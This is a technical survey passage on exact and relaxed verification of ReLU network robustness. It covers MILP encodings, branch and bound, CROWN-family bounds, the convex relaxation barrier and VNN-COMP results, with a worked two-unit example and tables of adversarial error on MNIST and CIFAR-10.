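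*A randomized gradient-free attack on ReLU networks* (2018) divides the length of each attack's perturbation by the length of the provably smallest one, and reports both the average and the worst ratio. The worst ratio matters because an attack with a good average can still produce perturbations much longer than the smallest one on particular inputs, as with the image of the 9. The exact solver took more than 1,000 seconds per image, although the experimenters caution that their implementation may have been inefficient.

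In *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, Marro and Lombardi (2023) compared exact distances with the best result from a pool of seven attacks. On small MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, the pool overestimated the true distance by only 2.04% to 4.65% on average. The attack distances explained more than 99% of the variation in the exact ones, so the error was also predictable. They published the exact and approximate examples as a dataset, UG100, so that others can test new attacks without running a solver. The networks differ from those of 2017, so using several attacks may not account for all of the improvement over 12%.

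They also propose a defence, Counter-Attack, which attacks each input it receives and checks whether the label changes within ε. If the input is an adversarial example within ε of the original image, then the original is a nearby point with a different label, so an exact attack is certain to find a change. A heuristic attack may miss it. The guarantee therefore requires an exact search for every input, which is feasible only for small networks.

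### Counterexamples in later verifiers

Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, began as a new implementation of the same procedure. *Global Optimization of Objective Functions Represented by ReLU Networks* (2020) extends Marabou to search for the minimum perturbation directly instead of by binary search. Binary search repeats work because each query covers much of the same region as the previous one, and an ordinary verifier starts from scratch every time.

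To search for counterexamples, Reluplex repairs one violated ReLU at a time. Marabou's current default procedure, DeepSoI, instead adds up the violations of all the ReLUs and tries to reduce the total, using some random choices. A total of zero means the trial values match what the real network computes, so the solver has found a counterexample. Wu, Zeljić and colleagues report in *Efficient Neural Network Analysis with Sum-of-Infeasibilities* (2022) that DeepSoI can improve on the perturbations found by a recent adversarial attack.

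Some counterexamples show faults other than a wrong label. *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) describes a search for infinite loops in a robot's navigation. The query chains several copies of the network, one for each time step, and requires the last state to equal the first. Marabou found loops where gradient-based searches had found none, and researchers have since observed such loops in the physical robot. When there is no counterexample, Marabou can write out a proof for a separate program to check. It did so for 113 of 180 queries about the aircraft networks. Checking the proof separately reduces the need to trust the solver's code, in which *SoundnessBench* later exposed bugs.

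Counterexamples can also serve as training data. Katz and colleagues planned to retrain one of the aircraft networks after Reluplex found an input on which the network gave inconsistent advice. In *Conv-Reluplex*, Xu, Li and colleagues do this for a convolutional network on MNIST. Such a network first extracts features from the image with convolution and pooling layers, then classifies those features with fully connected layers. Conv-Reluplex runs Reluplex only on the fully connected layers. When Reluplex finds altered features that lead to a wrong label, the program works backwards through the earlier layers, solving linear constraints to build an image that produces those features. If the constraints conflict, no such image exists and the program discards the counterexample.

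The δ in these queries therefore limits changes to the features, not to the pixels. For one handwritten 6, Reluplex proved that no change of up to 0.2 per feature alters the label, but with a limit of 0.3 it found a change that makes the label 5. Neither number measures the distance between images, and the reconstruction does not minimise that distance. The resulting picture of the 6 is visibly noisy but still readable.

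For retraining, Xu and colleagues generated 200 adversarial images from each of the digits 1, 3 and 6. They mixed half with ordinary images for training and kept the other half for testing. Accuracy on the test half rose from 0% to 99.65%, while accuracy on ordinary images fell from 94.98% to 94.89%. The starting accuracy was 0% because every adversarial image was made to fool the original network. The test images came from the same digits and procedure as the training images, so the 99.65% doesn't measure resistance to new attacks on the retrained network.

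Running the verifier again is a better test, and they did this for one image of each digit, allowing each feature to change by up to 0.6. For the 3 and the 6, the number of wrong labels the network could be made to give fell from two to none after retraining. For the 1, it fell from five to two, so Reluplex could still find adversarial features.

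## One mixed-integer program that returns a proof or an attack

General-purpose optimisation software can answer the same queries as Reluplex if we write the network as a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Several groups published such programs in 2017. The program has a solution exactly when the region contains an adversarial example, so the solver is a complete verifier.

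### Encoding a ReLU

The ReLUs are the only part of the network that is not already linear. Write z for the number that enters a unit and y = max(z, 0) for the number that leaves it, and suppose we know that z always lies between a negative number l and a positive number u. The encoding adds a variable a, which must be either 0 or 1, and four inequalities:

y ≤ z − l(1 − a)

y ≥ z

y ≤ u·a

y ≥ 0

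If a = 1, the first inequality becomes y ≤ z, and together with y ≥ z it gives y = z. Since y cannot be negative, z cannot be either, and y ≤ u adds no further restriction. If a = 0, the third inequality becomes y ≤ 0, so y = 0. Then y ≥ z gives z ≤ 0, and the first inequality becomes 0 ≤ z − l, which holds because l is a lower bound on z. So a = 1 means the unit is on, and a = 0 means it is off. When z = 0, a can take either value, and y = 0 in both cases.

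The limits l and u must hold for every input in the region. If they were too narrow, the inequalities would exclude values the network can produce, and the solver might "prove" that a vulnerable network is robust. Limits that are too wide don't affect correctness, but they slow the search, often greatly.

With more than two labels, the margin depends on the highest score among the rival labels. Tjeng and colleagues encode this maximum similarly, using one 0-or-1 variable for each rival label and requiring exactly one of these variables to equal 1.

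### The feasibility program and the minimum-distance program

To decide whether x has an adversarial example within ε, the solver looks for values of all the variables that meet these conditions:

- x′ is a valid input and lies within ε of x
- the linear equations of every layer and the four inequalities of every ReLU hold
- m(x′) ≤ 0

Linear programs do not allow strict inequalities, so a tie between two labels counts as a success for the attacker. If the solver finds a solution, the x′ in it is the attack. If it proves that the conditions contradict each other, that proof is a certificate of radius ε. *An approach to reachability analysis for feed-forward ReLU neural networks* (Lomuscio and Maganti, 2017) states this equivalence between solutions and attacks as a theorem. Running the network on an adversarial example produces values that satisfy every constraint, and conversely, any values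 that satisfy every constraint are the ones the network computes for that x′.

Proving robustness can take more evidence than demonstrating an attack. Marro and Lombardi prove that deciding whether an adversarial example exists is NP-complete and that deciding whether the classifier is robust is coNP-complete. An attack is therefore quick to check, but unless NP = coNP, some robust classifiers have no short proof of their robustness. A solver's proof consists of every case it ruled out. Marro and Lombardi also show that finding weights that make a network robust, even at a single input, is harder still, assuming a standard conjecture in complexity theory. They offer this as a reason why attacks have so often defeated new defences, but their results concern the worst case and may not describe typical networks.

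The second program drops the limit ε and minimises the distance instead, so a solver that runs to completion finds r* without a binary search. For the ℓ∞ distance, the solver minimises one new variable t, which must be at least as large as the absolute change to every pixel. For ℓ1, each pixel gets its own variable bounding its change, and the solver minimises their sum. Neither version adds integer variables, whereas Carlini and colleagues had to give Reluplex an extra ReLU for every pixel to measure ℓ1 distance. The ℓ2 distance makes the objective quadratic, which requires a solver that can handle mixed-integer quadratic programs.

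### A network with two hidden units

A small network shows how the exact answer differs from cheaper bounds. It has two inputs and two hidden units:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

m = 1 − h₁ − h₂

At the input (0, 0), both units return 0 and the margin is 1. The attacker may change each coordinate by up to ε, so the allowed inputs form a square around the origin. The attack succeeds if h₁ + h₂ exceeds 1. Within the square, the input to each unit lies between −2ε and 2ε, so l = −2ε and u = 2ε.

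Interval arithmetic bounds the margin with the least computation. It computes each unit's range separately and combines the extremes. Each unit outputs at most 2ε, so the margin is at least 1 − 4ε. This bound is loose because the units cannot both output 2ε for the same input. Setting h₁ = 2ε requires x₂ = ε, while setting h₂ = 2ε requires x₂ = −ε.

The linear relaxation keeps all the constraints but lets each a take any value between 0 and 1. This turns the program into an ordinary linear program, which solvers can handle quickly. The four inequalities then allow any y between max(z, 0) and a straight line that rises from 0 at z = l to u at z = u:

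y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

In the example, h₁ is at most (x₁ + x₂ + 2ε)/2 and h₂ is at most (x₁ − x₂ + 2ε)/2. When we add these bounds, the x₂ terms cancel, so h₁ + h₂ is at most x₁ + 2ε, which is at most 3ε. The margin is therefore at least 1 − 3ε.

We can find the exact minimum by checking which units are on. If both are on, h₁ + h₂ = 2x₁, which is at most 2ε. If only one is on, its output is at most 2ε, and if both are off, the sum is zero. The smallest margin is therefore 1 − 2ε, which reaches zero at ε = 1/2, so r* = 1/2.

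| Method | Lower bound on the margin | Value at ε = 0.4 | Certifies radii up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | 1 − 4ε | −0.6 | 1/4 |
| Linear relaxation | 1 − 3ε | −0.2 | 1/3 |
| Exact | 1 − 2ε | 0.2 | 1/2 |

At ε = 0.4 the network is robust, but neither of the methods that need less computation can prove it. The relaxation produces an apparent counterexample at the input (0.4, 0), where both units receive 0.4. With a = 0.75 for each unit, the relaxed inequalities allow both to return 0.6, which gives a margin of −0.2. The real units return 0.4 each, so the real margin is 0.2.

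### Branch and bound

The impossible value a = 0.75 also tells the solver where to go next. Since a must be 0 or 1, the solver can treat these as separate cases and compute a new relaxation for each. Splitting on unit 1 at ε = 0.4 gives:

- **Unit 1 off.** Now h₁ = 0 and h₂ is at most 0.8, so the margin is at least 0.2. This case is settled, whatever unit 2 does.
- **Unit 1 on.** Now h₁ = x₁ + x₂, but the solver still relaxes unit 2. At (0.4, 0.4), h₁ is 0.8 and the relaxation lets h₂ be 0.4 although the real unit returns 0. The bound is still −0.2, so this case needs another split.
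- **Unit 1 on, unit 2 off.** The sum is h₁ alone, which is at most 0.8, so the margin is at least 0.2.
- **Both units on.** The sum is 2x₁, which is at most 0.8, so the margin is at least 0.2.

The three cases that need no further splitting (the leaves of the search tree) cover every input in the square. All three have a positive bound, so together they certify radius 0.4.

This procedure is branch and bound. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Lu and colleagues, 2019) describes it in a general form that includes Reluplex as a special case. The search tracks an upper bound, which is the lowest margin found so far at any actual input, and a lower bound, which is the lowest bound among the cases still open. Each step splits an open case, either by fixing a ReLU, as above, or by cutting the input region into smaller pieces, and then computes bounds for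 the parts. A case whose lower bound exceeds the upper bound cannot contain the minimum, so the search discards it. The search stops when the upper and lower bounds differ by less than a chosen tolerance.

*A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2017), an earlier version of the same work, points out that a heuristic is good enough for the upper bound, so the search can use an attack to find one. In the example at ε = 0.4, running the real network on the false counterexample (0.4, 0) gives an upper bound of 0.2. The lower bound starts at −0.2, stays there after the first split and rises to 0.2 after the second, matching the upper bound. If we only want to know whether an attack exists, the search can discard every case with a positive lower bound and stop as soon as it finds an input with a negative margin.

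At ε = 0.6 the solver stops almost immediately. The relaxed margin is lowest on the right-hand edge of the square, for instance at (0.6, 0). At that point the real network gives h₁ = h₂ = 0.6 and a margin of −0.2, so the input is adversarial.

A gradient attack that starts at the origin misses it. Both units receive exactly zero, where the slope of a ReLU is undefined and common software sets it to zero. The gradient of the margin is then zero, so the attack does not move. The gradient is also zero throughout the left-hand quarter of the square, where x₁ is below −|x₂|, because both units are off. From the other three quarters, following the gradient leads to the right-hand edge. A single random start therefore fails one time in four, but repeated random starts would soon succeed.

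Dutta, Jha and colleagues (2017), in *Output Range Analysis for Deep Neural Networks*, use a mixed-integer solver to move gradient searches out of such places. Their tool, Sherlock, finds the largest value a network can output. It follows the gradient upward until it stalls at some value v, then uses the solver to look for an input with a value of at least v + δ, where δ is a small tolerance. If there is one, the climb resumes from that input. If not, v is within δ of the maximum. Each round raises the value by at least δ, so the process must end. Suppose we maximise h₁ + h₂ at ε = 0.6, starting from (−0.3, 0), where both units are off. The climb is stuck at 0, but the solver returns an input where at least one unit is on. From there the climb reaches 1.2, and the solver proves that no input does better by δ or more.

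### What a timeout leaves

If the solver runs out of time after the first split at ε = 0.4, its only useful result is that the minimum margin lies between −0.2 and 0.2. This interval contains zero, so the solver can neither certify the input nor return an attack.

The minimum-distance program gives a more useful result if the solver stops early. Suppose we already have the attack at distance 0.6, so the solver needs to search only the square with ε = 0.6, where each unit receives a number between −1.2 and 1.2. Before any splits, the relaxation gives a useless lower bound of zero on the distance. After splitting on unit 1, the bound is 0.4 if the unit is off and 0.2 if it is on. Stopping here would still prove that r* lies between 0.2 and 0.6. If the solver continues, it splits the case where unit 1 is on and finds that both parts need a distance of at least 0.5. The case where unit 1 is off,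 with its bound of 0.4, must also be split, and its parts contain no attack closer than 0.5, so r* = 0.5.

The lower bound in such a search is a valid certificate at every moment, and the best input found so far is a valid attack. (This assumes exact arithmetic, whereas solvers round.)

### Earlier mixed-integer verifiers

Others had used this kind of program for several purposes before Tjeng and colleagues. Lomuscio and Maganti checked a neural network that balances a pole on a moving cart by pushing the cart left or right. The solver proved that the controller always meets three specifications. For a fourth, it found a state in less than a second in which the controller pushes the cart the wrong way.

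*Maximum Resilience of Artificial Neural Networks* (Cheng, Nührenberg and Ruess, 2017) seeks a guarantee for the whole network instead of one image. It minimises the ℓ1 perturbation over every input that the network assigns to a given label with enough confidence, so the solver has to choose the original input as well as the change to it. For one driving network with 70 hidden units, this took about 37 minutes with 360 parallel threads. The paper also tests the easier task of checking single images. On an MNIST network with 200 hidden units, the solver settled only four of ten queries within an hour when l and u came from interval arithmetic. Computing tighter limits from several layers at once, and splitting on units in the early layers first, raised this to eight. But with the extra preparation, one query on a smaller network went from 0.3 seconds to more than five minutes.

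Fischetti and Jo (2017), in *Deep Neural Networks as 0-1 Mixed Integer Linear Programs*, used the program mainly as an attack. They searched for the smallest ℓ1 change that would turn an MNIST digit into a chosen wrong digit, and required the wrong label's score to be at least 20% higher than any other. Changing two or three pixels was often enough. Limiting each pixel to a change of 0.2 spread the changes over more pixels. Each such requirement adds only a few linear inequalities to the program, whereas an ordinary gradient attack would need redesigning. Because of the 20% requirement, the distances they found are upper bounds on r*, not exact values.

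Their results also show how much the solver's performance depends on the limits l and u. They tightened these limits layer by layer, solving a small program for each unit, and saved them for reuse. On their largest network, which had 70 hidden units, the solver with its default limits proved its attack optimal within 300 seconds in only 7% of runs, and the average gap between the best attack and the lower bound was 71.8%. With the tightened limits, it proved its attack optimal in 67% of runs, and the average gap fell to 11.4%.

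### Making the program smaller

If l is at least zero, the unit is always on and y = z. If u is at most zero, it is always off and y = 0. Tjeng and colleagues call such units stable. A stable unit needs no variable a, so it never causes a split. In the worked network, both units are unstable around the origin. But around the input (−1, 0) with ε = 0.4, each receives a number between −1.8 and −0.2, so both are always off, the margin is always 1, and the certificate needs no search.

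Proving that a unit is stable also takes time, so Tjeng and colleagues use a method they call progressive bound tightening. They first bound each unit with interval arithmetic. If these bounds show that the unit is stable, they stop, since tighter bounds would not change the program. Otherwise they solve linear programs to tighten the bounds. They treat rival labels similarly, dropping any label whose highest possible score is below another label's lowest.

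They also compute the limits only for inputs within ε of the image. If valid coordinates in the worked network run from −1 to 1, limits computed over that whole range would be −2 and 2, and the relaxed margin at ε = 0.4 would be −1.4 instead of −0.2. Using separate values for l and u tightens the relaxation further. Several earlier encodings used one number M for both, with l = −M and u = M. For a unit that receives between −0.1 and 0.9, M is 0.9, and the relaxation lets the unit return up to 0.45 when it receives zero. With separate limits, it can return at most 0.09.

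None of the earlier groups had released their code, so Tjeng and colleagues estimated the value of each improvement by removing it from their own verifier. They used the small certifiable MNIST network at ε = 0.1, on which the full verifier took an average of 3.52 seconds per image. Without progressive tightening, the time rose to 7.77 seconds. With limits for all valid inputs, it rose to 58 seconds, not counting an hour spent computing those limits once. With one number for both limits, it rose to 4,598 seconds. The comparison is indirect, but it shows that the program's formulation greatly affects solving time even when every version has the same solutions.

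Stable units also explain why a network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. Two of the MNIST networks have the same architecture, with 4,804 ReLUs each. On average, the one with certifiable training had 121 units that the verifier could not prove stable and took 3.52 seconds, while the one with adversarial training had 546 and took 136 seconds. The solver needed no branching for over 95% of images on the certifiable network. A CIFAR-10 residual network with 107,496 ReLUs took only 15 seconds per image because fewer than 2% of its units were unstable.

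The verifier was 100 to 1,000 times as fast as Reluplex on the previous section's task, finding minimum ℓ∞ distances for small MNIST networks. The Reluplex times came from another group's published experiments. Performance also depends on the solver. Tjeng and colleagues used Gurobi, a commercial program, which resolved every image for the certifiable network. With GLPK, a free alternative, almost 4% of images timed out on the same network.

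Zhao, Tsay and Kronqvist (2023), in *Model-based feature selection for neural networks*, note that the encoding's relaxation is weak and may force a solver to explore a huge number of cases. The four inequalities use only the range of z and ignore how z depends on the inputs. In the worked network, h₁ cannot exceed x₂ + ε. When unit 1 is on, h₁ = x₁ + x₂ and x₁ is at most ε, and when it is off, h₁ is 0 and x₂ + ε is at least 0. For the same reasons, h₂ cannot exceed ε − x₂. Adding these inequalities gives h₁ + h₂ ≤ 2ε, which proves the exact bound without any splits. For larger networks, including every inequality of this kind makes the program too big to solve easily. Zhao and colleagues point to a compromise that groups a unit's inputs into a few parts, which is often faster than using either the original four inequalities or the full set.

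### Exact error rates

Tjeng and colleagues applied the verifier to the full test sets of MNIST and CIFAR-10. The table gives the adversarial error the verifier found under ℓ∞ perturbations, alongside the lower bound from PGD and the upper bound from earlier certificates. Where the verifier reached its 1,200-second limit on some images, its column gives a range.

| Network and training | ε | PGD | Exact verifier | Earlier certificates |
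|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small convolutional, certifiable | 0.1 | 4.11% | 4.38% | 5.82% |
| Same | 0.2 | 9.54% | 10.68% | 17.50% |
| Same | 0.3 | 22.70% | 25.79% | 35.03% |
| Same | 0.4 | 39.22% | 48.98% | 62.49% |
| MNIST, large convolutional, certifiable | 0.1 | 2.62% | 2.73–2.74% | 4.45% |
| Same | 0.3 | 19.70% | 24.12–24.19% | 41.98% |
| MNIST, small convolutional, adversarial | 0.1 | 4.10% | 4.21–7.21% | none |
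| MNIST, two hidden layers, adversarial | 0.1 | 9.03% | 9.74% | 15.41% |
| MNIST, one hidden layer, certifiable | 0.1 | 11.51% | 14.36–30.81% | 34.77% |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional, certifiable | 2/255 | 48.23% | 49.84–50.20% | 53.59% |
| CIFAR-10, residual, certifiable | 8/255 | 76.52% | 77.29–77.60% | 78.52% |

"Same" refers to the architecture and training method. Each value of ε has its own network, trained to resist perturbations of that size.

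The verifier resolved every image for five of the eleven networks: the four small certifiable convolutional networks for MNIST and the adversarially trained network with two hidden layers. For the large convolutional networks, it left one image undecided at ε = 0.1 and seven at ε = 0.3. For the two CIFAR-10 networks, it left 36 and 31 undecided. The range stayed wide for only two networks, the adversarially trained convolutional network, with 300 undecided images, and the network with one hidden layer, with 1,645.

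That last network has only 500 ReLUs, but on average 298 of them were unstable and the verifier could not eliminate any rival labels. An earlier incomplete verifier, designed together with the network's training method, had certified 372 of the images on which the exact verifier timed out. Combining both sets of certificates would lower the upper bound from 30.81% to 27.09%.

Tjeng and colleagues noticed that many of this network's weights were close to zero, so they set 80% of the weights in the first layer and 25% in the second to exactly zero and rescaled the rest. The ordinary test error barely changed, from 4.18% to 4.22%, while the upper bound on adversarial error fell from 30.81% to 18.26%. The lower bound rose slightly, from 14.36% to 15.03%, so there is no sign that the new network is more robust. It is mainly easier to verify, which anyone comparing only the upper bounds would have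 mistaken for greater robustness.

At ε = 0.1, most of the gap between attack and certificate on the small certifiable network came from loose certificates, but at ε = 0.4 the attack was also far from the exact result. Of the 10,000 images, the network got 2,613 wrong without any perturbation, and another 2,285 were open to attack. PGD found an adversarial example for 1,309 of these and missed 976, or 43%, compared with 11% at ε = 0.1. The earlier certificates failed to certify 1,351 images that were robust. PGD alone would have put the network's accuracy under attack at about 61%, when it was 51%.

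### Why PGD misses examples near the limit

PGD failed mostly on images whose minimum distortion, r*, was only slightly below ε. For the four small certifiable networks, Tjeng and colleagues grouped the vulnerable images by their exact r*, in steps of 0.01, and measured how often PGD succeeded in each group from a single random starting point. It nearly always succeeded when r* was small, but its success rate dropped sharply as r* approached ε.

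Their explanation is that PGD succeeds only if it starts in the basin of attraction of some adversarial example, the set of points from which following the gradient leads to that example. If r* is much smaller than ε, adversarial examples probably fill a large part of the allowed region, and their basins cover more of it. If r* is just below ε, only a small part near the edge is adversarial, so a random start is less likely to lead there.

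This is only a tendency. In the worked network at ε = 0.6, only about 9% of the square is adversarial, yet PGD succeeds from 75% of the starting points in the square. As ε falls to 0.5, the adversarial region shrinks towards zero, but the share of starting points from which PGD succeeds stays the same. Tjeng and colleagues found that, for images with the same r*, PGD failed more often on networks trained for larger ε, so the distance alone does not determine how hard an example is to find.

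The pattern could be exploited to make a network look more robust than it is. Tjeng and colleagues point out that a network trained to have as many adversarial examples as possible just inside ε would seem robust to PGD but still be vulnerable to perturbations within ε.

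## Relaxed bounds and how branch and bound closes the gap

A mixed-integer solver can show that a network is not robust even when PGD finds no adversarial examples, but it can run out of time when a few hundred units are unstable. Verifiers for larger networks therefore begin with bounds that take little computation and split the problem into cases only where those bounds are too loose. The most successful ones build on CROWN, which passes linear functions backwards through the network.

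### Replacing each ReLU with two lines

Suppose the number z that enters a unit lies between a negative l and a positive u for every input in the allowed region. CROWN puts one straight line below the ReLU and one above it:

αz ≤ max(z, 0) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), where α is any number from 0 to 1

CROWN keeps the upper line from the linear relaxation of the mixed-integer program but replaces the relaxation's two lower limits, 0 and z, with a single line. This can loosen the bound, but the verifier no longer needs a linear-programming solver.

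The computation starts from the margin, which is a linear function of the last hidden layer's outputs. To bound the margin from below, CROWN replaces each unit with a positive coefficient by its lower line and each unit with a negative coefficient by its upper line. The result is a linear function of that layer's inputs, which are linear functions of the previous layer's outputs. Repeating the replacement layer by layer yields a linear function of the input that never exceeds the margin in the region. By the formula for linear classifiers, the minimum of this function over the region is its value at x minus ε times the dual norm of its coefficients.

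In the two-unit network from the previous section, both units have a coefficient of −1. At ε = 0.4, their upper lines give

m ≥ 1 − (x₁ + x₂ + 0.8)/2 − (x₁ − x₂ + 0.8)/2 = 0.2 − x₁

Since x₁ is at most 0.4, the margin is at least −0.2, the same bound as the linear program gave.

The limits l and u come from the same procedure. Starting with the first layer, the verifier bounds each unit's input as it would bound the margin. Each layer requires a pass back through all the earlier ones, so the running time grows with the square of the depth. Weng, Zhang and colleagues report in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* that their version, Fast-Lin, handled networks with up to seven layers and more than 10,000 units within tens of seconds on one processor core. On small networks, the exact distances from the exact solver Reluplex were two to three times Fast-Lin's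 certified radii, but Fast-Lin was more than 10,000 times as fast.

Verifiers of this kind differ mainly in how they set α. Fast-Lin sets it to u/(u − l), which makes the two lines parallel. CROWN sets it separately for each unit to reduce the error. A later version, α-CROWN, adjusts all the slopes by gradient ascent to maximize the final bound.

A network with one uncertain unit shows how much the slope can matter. Suppose its margin is

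m = 0.5 − x + 4·max(x, 0)

for inputs x between −1 and 1. (A second unit that is always on can supply the term −x.) The margin is lowest at x = 0, where it is 0.5, so the network is robust. With parallel lines, α is 1/2 and the bound is 0.5 + x, which falls to −0.5 at x = −1. With α = 0, the bound is 0.5 − x, which falls to −0.5 at x = 1. With α = 1/4, the terms in x cancel and the bound is exactly 0.5.

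α-CROWN follows a gradient to adjust the slopes and raise the bound. It can stop at any time because any slope from 0 to 1 gives a sound bound. PGD also follows a gradient, but it adjusts the input to lower the margin.

### Why errors accumulate with depth

Every unstable unit adds some error, because its two lines enclose values that the real unit cannot return. The limits l and u add more error because they bound each unit separately. They allow two units in the same layer to reach their highest values together, even if no input makes both do so. In a deep network, limits that are too wide in one layer also widen the limits in the next.

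Suppose the two-unit network had a second layer with a single unit, g = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − 1), and the margin was 0.1 − g. At ε = 0.4, h₁ + h₂ never exceeds 0.8, so the new unit is always off and the margin is 0.1. But the relaxation of the first layer allows h₁ + h₂ to reach 1.2. The new unit's input then appears to range from −1 to 0.2, so the verifier treats a stable unit as unstable. It lets g reach 0.2, which gives a lower bound of −0.1 on the margin, and it cannot certify the network. The error in the first layer has added a relaxed unit to the second, and in a deeper network the error from that unit would spread to later layers.

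### The convex barrier

Better slopes tighten the bound, and so does solving the full linear program. In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019), Salman, Yang and colleagues studied how far such improvements can go. They considered every method that replaces the nonlinear layers with convex limits, one layer at a time. Limits are convex if, for any two points they allow, they also allow every point on the line between them. For a single ReLU, the tightest convex limits form the triangle bounded by 0, z and the upper line.

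Some verifiers work instead on the dual problem. They assign a penalty weight to violating each constraint and search for the weights that give the highest lower bound. Salman and colleagues prove that, for common types of layer, the best dual bound equals the bound from the tightest layer-by-layer relaxation. That bound is therefore an upper limit, or "barrier", for both approaches.

To measure the ceiling, they solved linear programs to bound every unit and then the margin against every rival label. A network with 10,000 units needs roughly 100,000 linear programs for ten images. The experiments used more than 22 CPU-years on a cluster of 1,000 machines.

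They used binary search to find the largest ℓ∞ radius that this relaxation could certify for ten MNIST images. They compared it with the radius from a fast "greedy" method, which makes a single pass with fixed lines, and with the smallest distance at which PGD succeeded. The table gives averages for fully connected networks with 100 units in each hidden layer, and the median gap as a share of PGD's distance. A gap of 50% means PGD's distance is twice the certified radius.

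| Hidden layers and training | Greedy radius | Best relaxed radius | PGD distance | Median gap, best relaxation to PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, ordinary | 0.014 | 0.016 | 0.028 | 46% |
| 2, adversarial | 0.042 | 0.044 | 0.081 | 33% |
| 2, certifiable | 0.082 | 0.085 | 0.118 | 21% |
| 9, ordinary | 0.011 | 0.014 | 0.031 | 57% |
| 9, adversarial | 0.019 | 0.025 | 0.095 | 64% |
| 9, certifiable | 0.068 | 0.074 | 0.104 | 26% |

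For all the MNIST networks with ordinary or adversarial training, including several convolutional ones, the distance to the adversarial example PGD found was 1.5 to 5 times the certified radius. The ratio was highest for an adversarially trained network with nine layers of 500 units, and it was below 1.5 for networks trained to be certifiable. Solving the relaxation exactly did little to close the gap. The gap was wider for deeper networks, as one would expect if errors accumulate.

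Certifiable training helped less reliably on CIFAR-10. For the smallest convolutional network, the median gap was 43% with certifiable training, 44% with ordinary training and 25% with adversarial training. With only ten images per network, differences of a few points mean little, but Salman and colleagues found a substantial gap on almost every network they tested.

### Whether the certificate or the attack is loose

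Only the exact answer shows how much of such a gap comes from each side. Salman and colleagues obtained it for some small networks using Tjeng and colleagues' mixed-integer verifier. The next table gives bounds on the test-set adversarial error of four MNIST networks, each with two hidden layers and trained to be certifiable at its own ε.

| ε | PGD | Exact | Best relaxation | Vulnerable, missed by PGD | Robust, not certified |
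|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 13.39% | 14.45% | 17.24% | 1.06% | 2.79% |
| 0.2 | 33.85% | 36.33% | 37.50% | 2.48% | 1.17% |
| 0.3 | 57.29% | 59.85% | 60.17% | 2.56% | 0.32% |
| 0.4 | 81.85% | 83.17% | 83.62% | 1.32% | 0.45% |

The gap between PGD and the relaxation is almost the same at ε = 0.1 and ε = 0.2 (3.85 and 3.65 percentage points). The relaxation accounts for nearly three quarters of the gap at 0.1, while PGD accounts for about two thirds of it at 0.2, a difference that can't be seen from the two outer bounds alone.

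An exact solver that runs out of time can still show where part of a gap comes from. For an adversarially trained network with the same architecture, at ε = 0.1, PGD gave a lower bound of 15.86% on the error and the best relaxation gave an upper bound of 61.59%. With an hour per image, the exact solver narrowed this range to between 16.25% and 34.37%. At least 27 points of the 46-point gap therefore came from the relaxation and at least 0.4 from PGD, while the remaining 18 could come from either.

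### Adding splits to bound propagation

The barrier applies to a relaxation that covers the whole region at once. Branch and bound avoids it by splitting unstable units into an "on" case and an "off" case, neither of which needs relaxing.

A split also restricts the inputs, so the "off" case includes only those for which z is at most zero. CROWN can replace a switched-off unit with zero, but its last step minimises a linear function over the full ball around x. If that step leaves out the restriction, the minimum may be at an input that belongs to the other case.

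In the network with margin m = 0.5 − x + 4·max(x, 0), the unit is off only when x is at most zero. The margin is then 0.5 − x, which is at least 0.5. A verifier that fixes the unit as off but still minimises over all x from −1 to 1 gets a bound of −0.5, at x = 1, where the unit is on.

β-CROWN corrects this by adding the restriction to the bound with an adjustable multiplier β, which must not be negative. In the "off" case, x is at most zero, so βx is too, and adding it can only lower the function. The verifier can therefore use

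m ≥ 0.5 − x + βx

With β = 1, the terms in x cancel and the bound is 0.5 for every x from −1 to 1. In the "on" case, the margin is 0.5 + 3x and x is at least zero, so subtracting 3x gives a lower bound of 0.5 again. Both bounds are positive, so the two cases together certify the network.

In a deep network, z depends on earlier layers, so restricting it constrains many input coordinates jointly. β-CROWN gives each split unit its own multiplier, β, and includes it in the backward pass. As with α, every permitted value of β gives a sound bound, and gradient ascent searches for a value that makes the bound tighter. Graphics processors can run these passes much more efficiently than they can run a general linear-programming solver, so the search can examine many more cases in the same time.

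The verifier α,β-CROWN combines these methods. It won the latest competition, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). It also uses cutting planes, which are extra inequalities that remove impossible combinations of values. One example is h₁ + h₂ ≤ 2ε, which was enough to prove the exact bound for the two-unit network without any splits. For smaller networks, α,β-CROWN can pass the problem to a mixed-integer solver, with limits l and u from α-CROWN.

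### The same search as an attack

Each time CROWN bounds a case, it also finds the input at which its linear function is lowest. Running the real network on that input takes almost no time, and if the margin is negative, the input is an adversarial example. According to Salman and colleagues, the early verifier Neurify combined relaxed bounds with branch and bound to produce adversarial examples in this way.

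Branch and bound can succeed where gradient descent fails because it doesn't depend on a starting point. Gradient descent follows the slope set by the units that are on at its current input, whereas branch and bound chooses which units are on, then looks for the best input under that choice. The lower bounds rule out cases that contain no adversarial example, which leaves more time to search the others. Zhang and colleagues turned this search into an attack in *A Branch and Bound Framework for Stronger Adversarial Attacks of ReLU Networks* (2022), and found adversarial examples that gradient methods had missed.

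Unlike a verifier, an attacker can also drop a case that looks unpromising without proving it safe. The search can then no longer certify robustness, but any adversarial example it finds is still valid.

### The competition record

The annual VNN-COMP competition is the broadest comparison of tools that look for both attacks and proofs. The 2025 competition had eight teams and 25 benchmarks, according to Kaulen and colleagues. In 2026, there were 13 tools and 30 benchmarks. Tool developers voted 24 of the benchmarks into the regular track, which had 3,373 instances, each consisting of a network, a property to check and a time limit. The time limits averaged about 140 seconds.

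Most tools run an attack before attempting a proof. NNV samples inputs for counterexamples, then tries a loose relaxation, a tighter one and finally an exact analysis if there is time. Agate runs an attack and a branch-and-bound search in parallel. CORA repeatedly shrinks a region that encloses all the unsafe inputs, and if the region becomes empty, that proves there are none.

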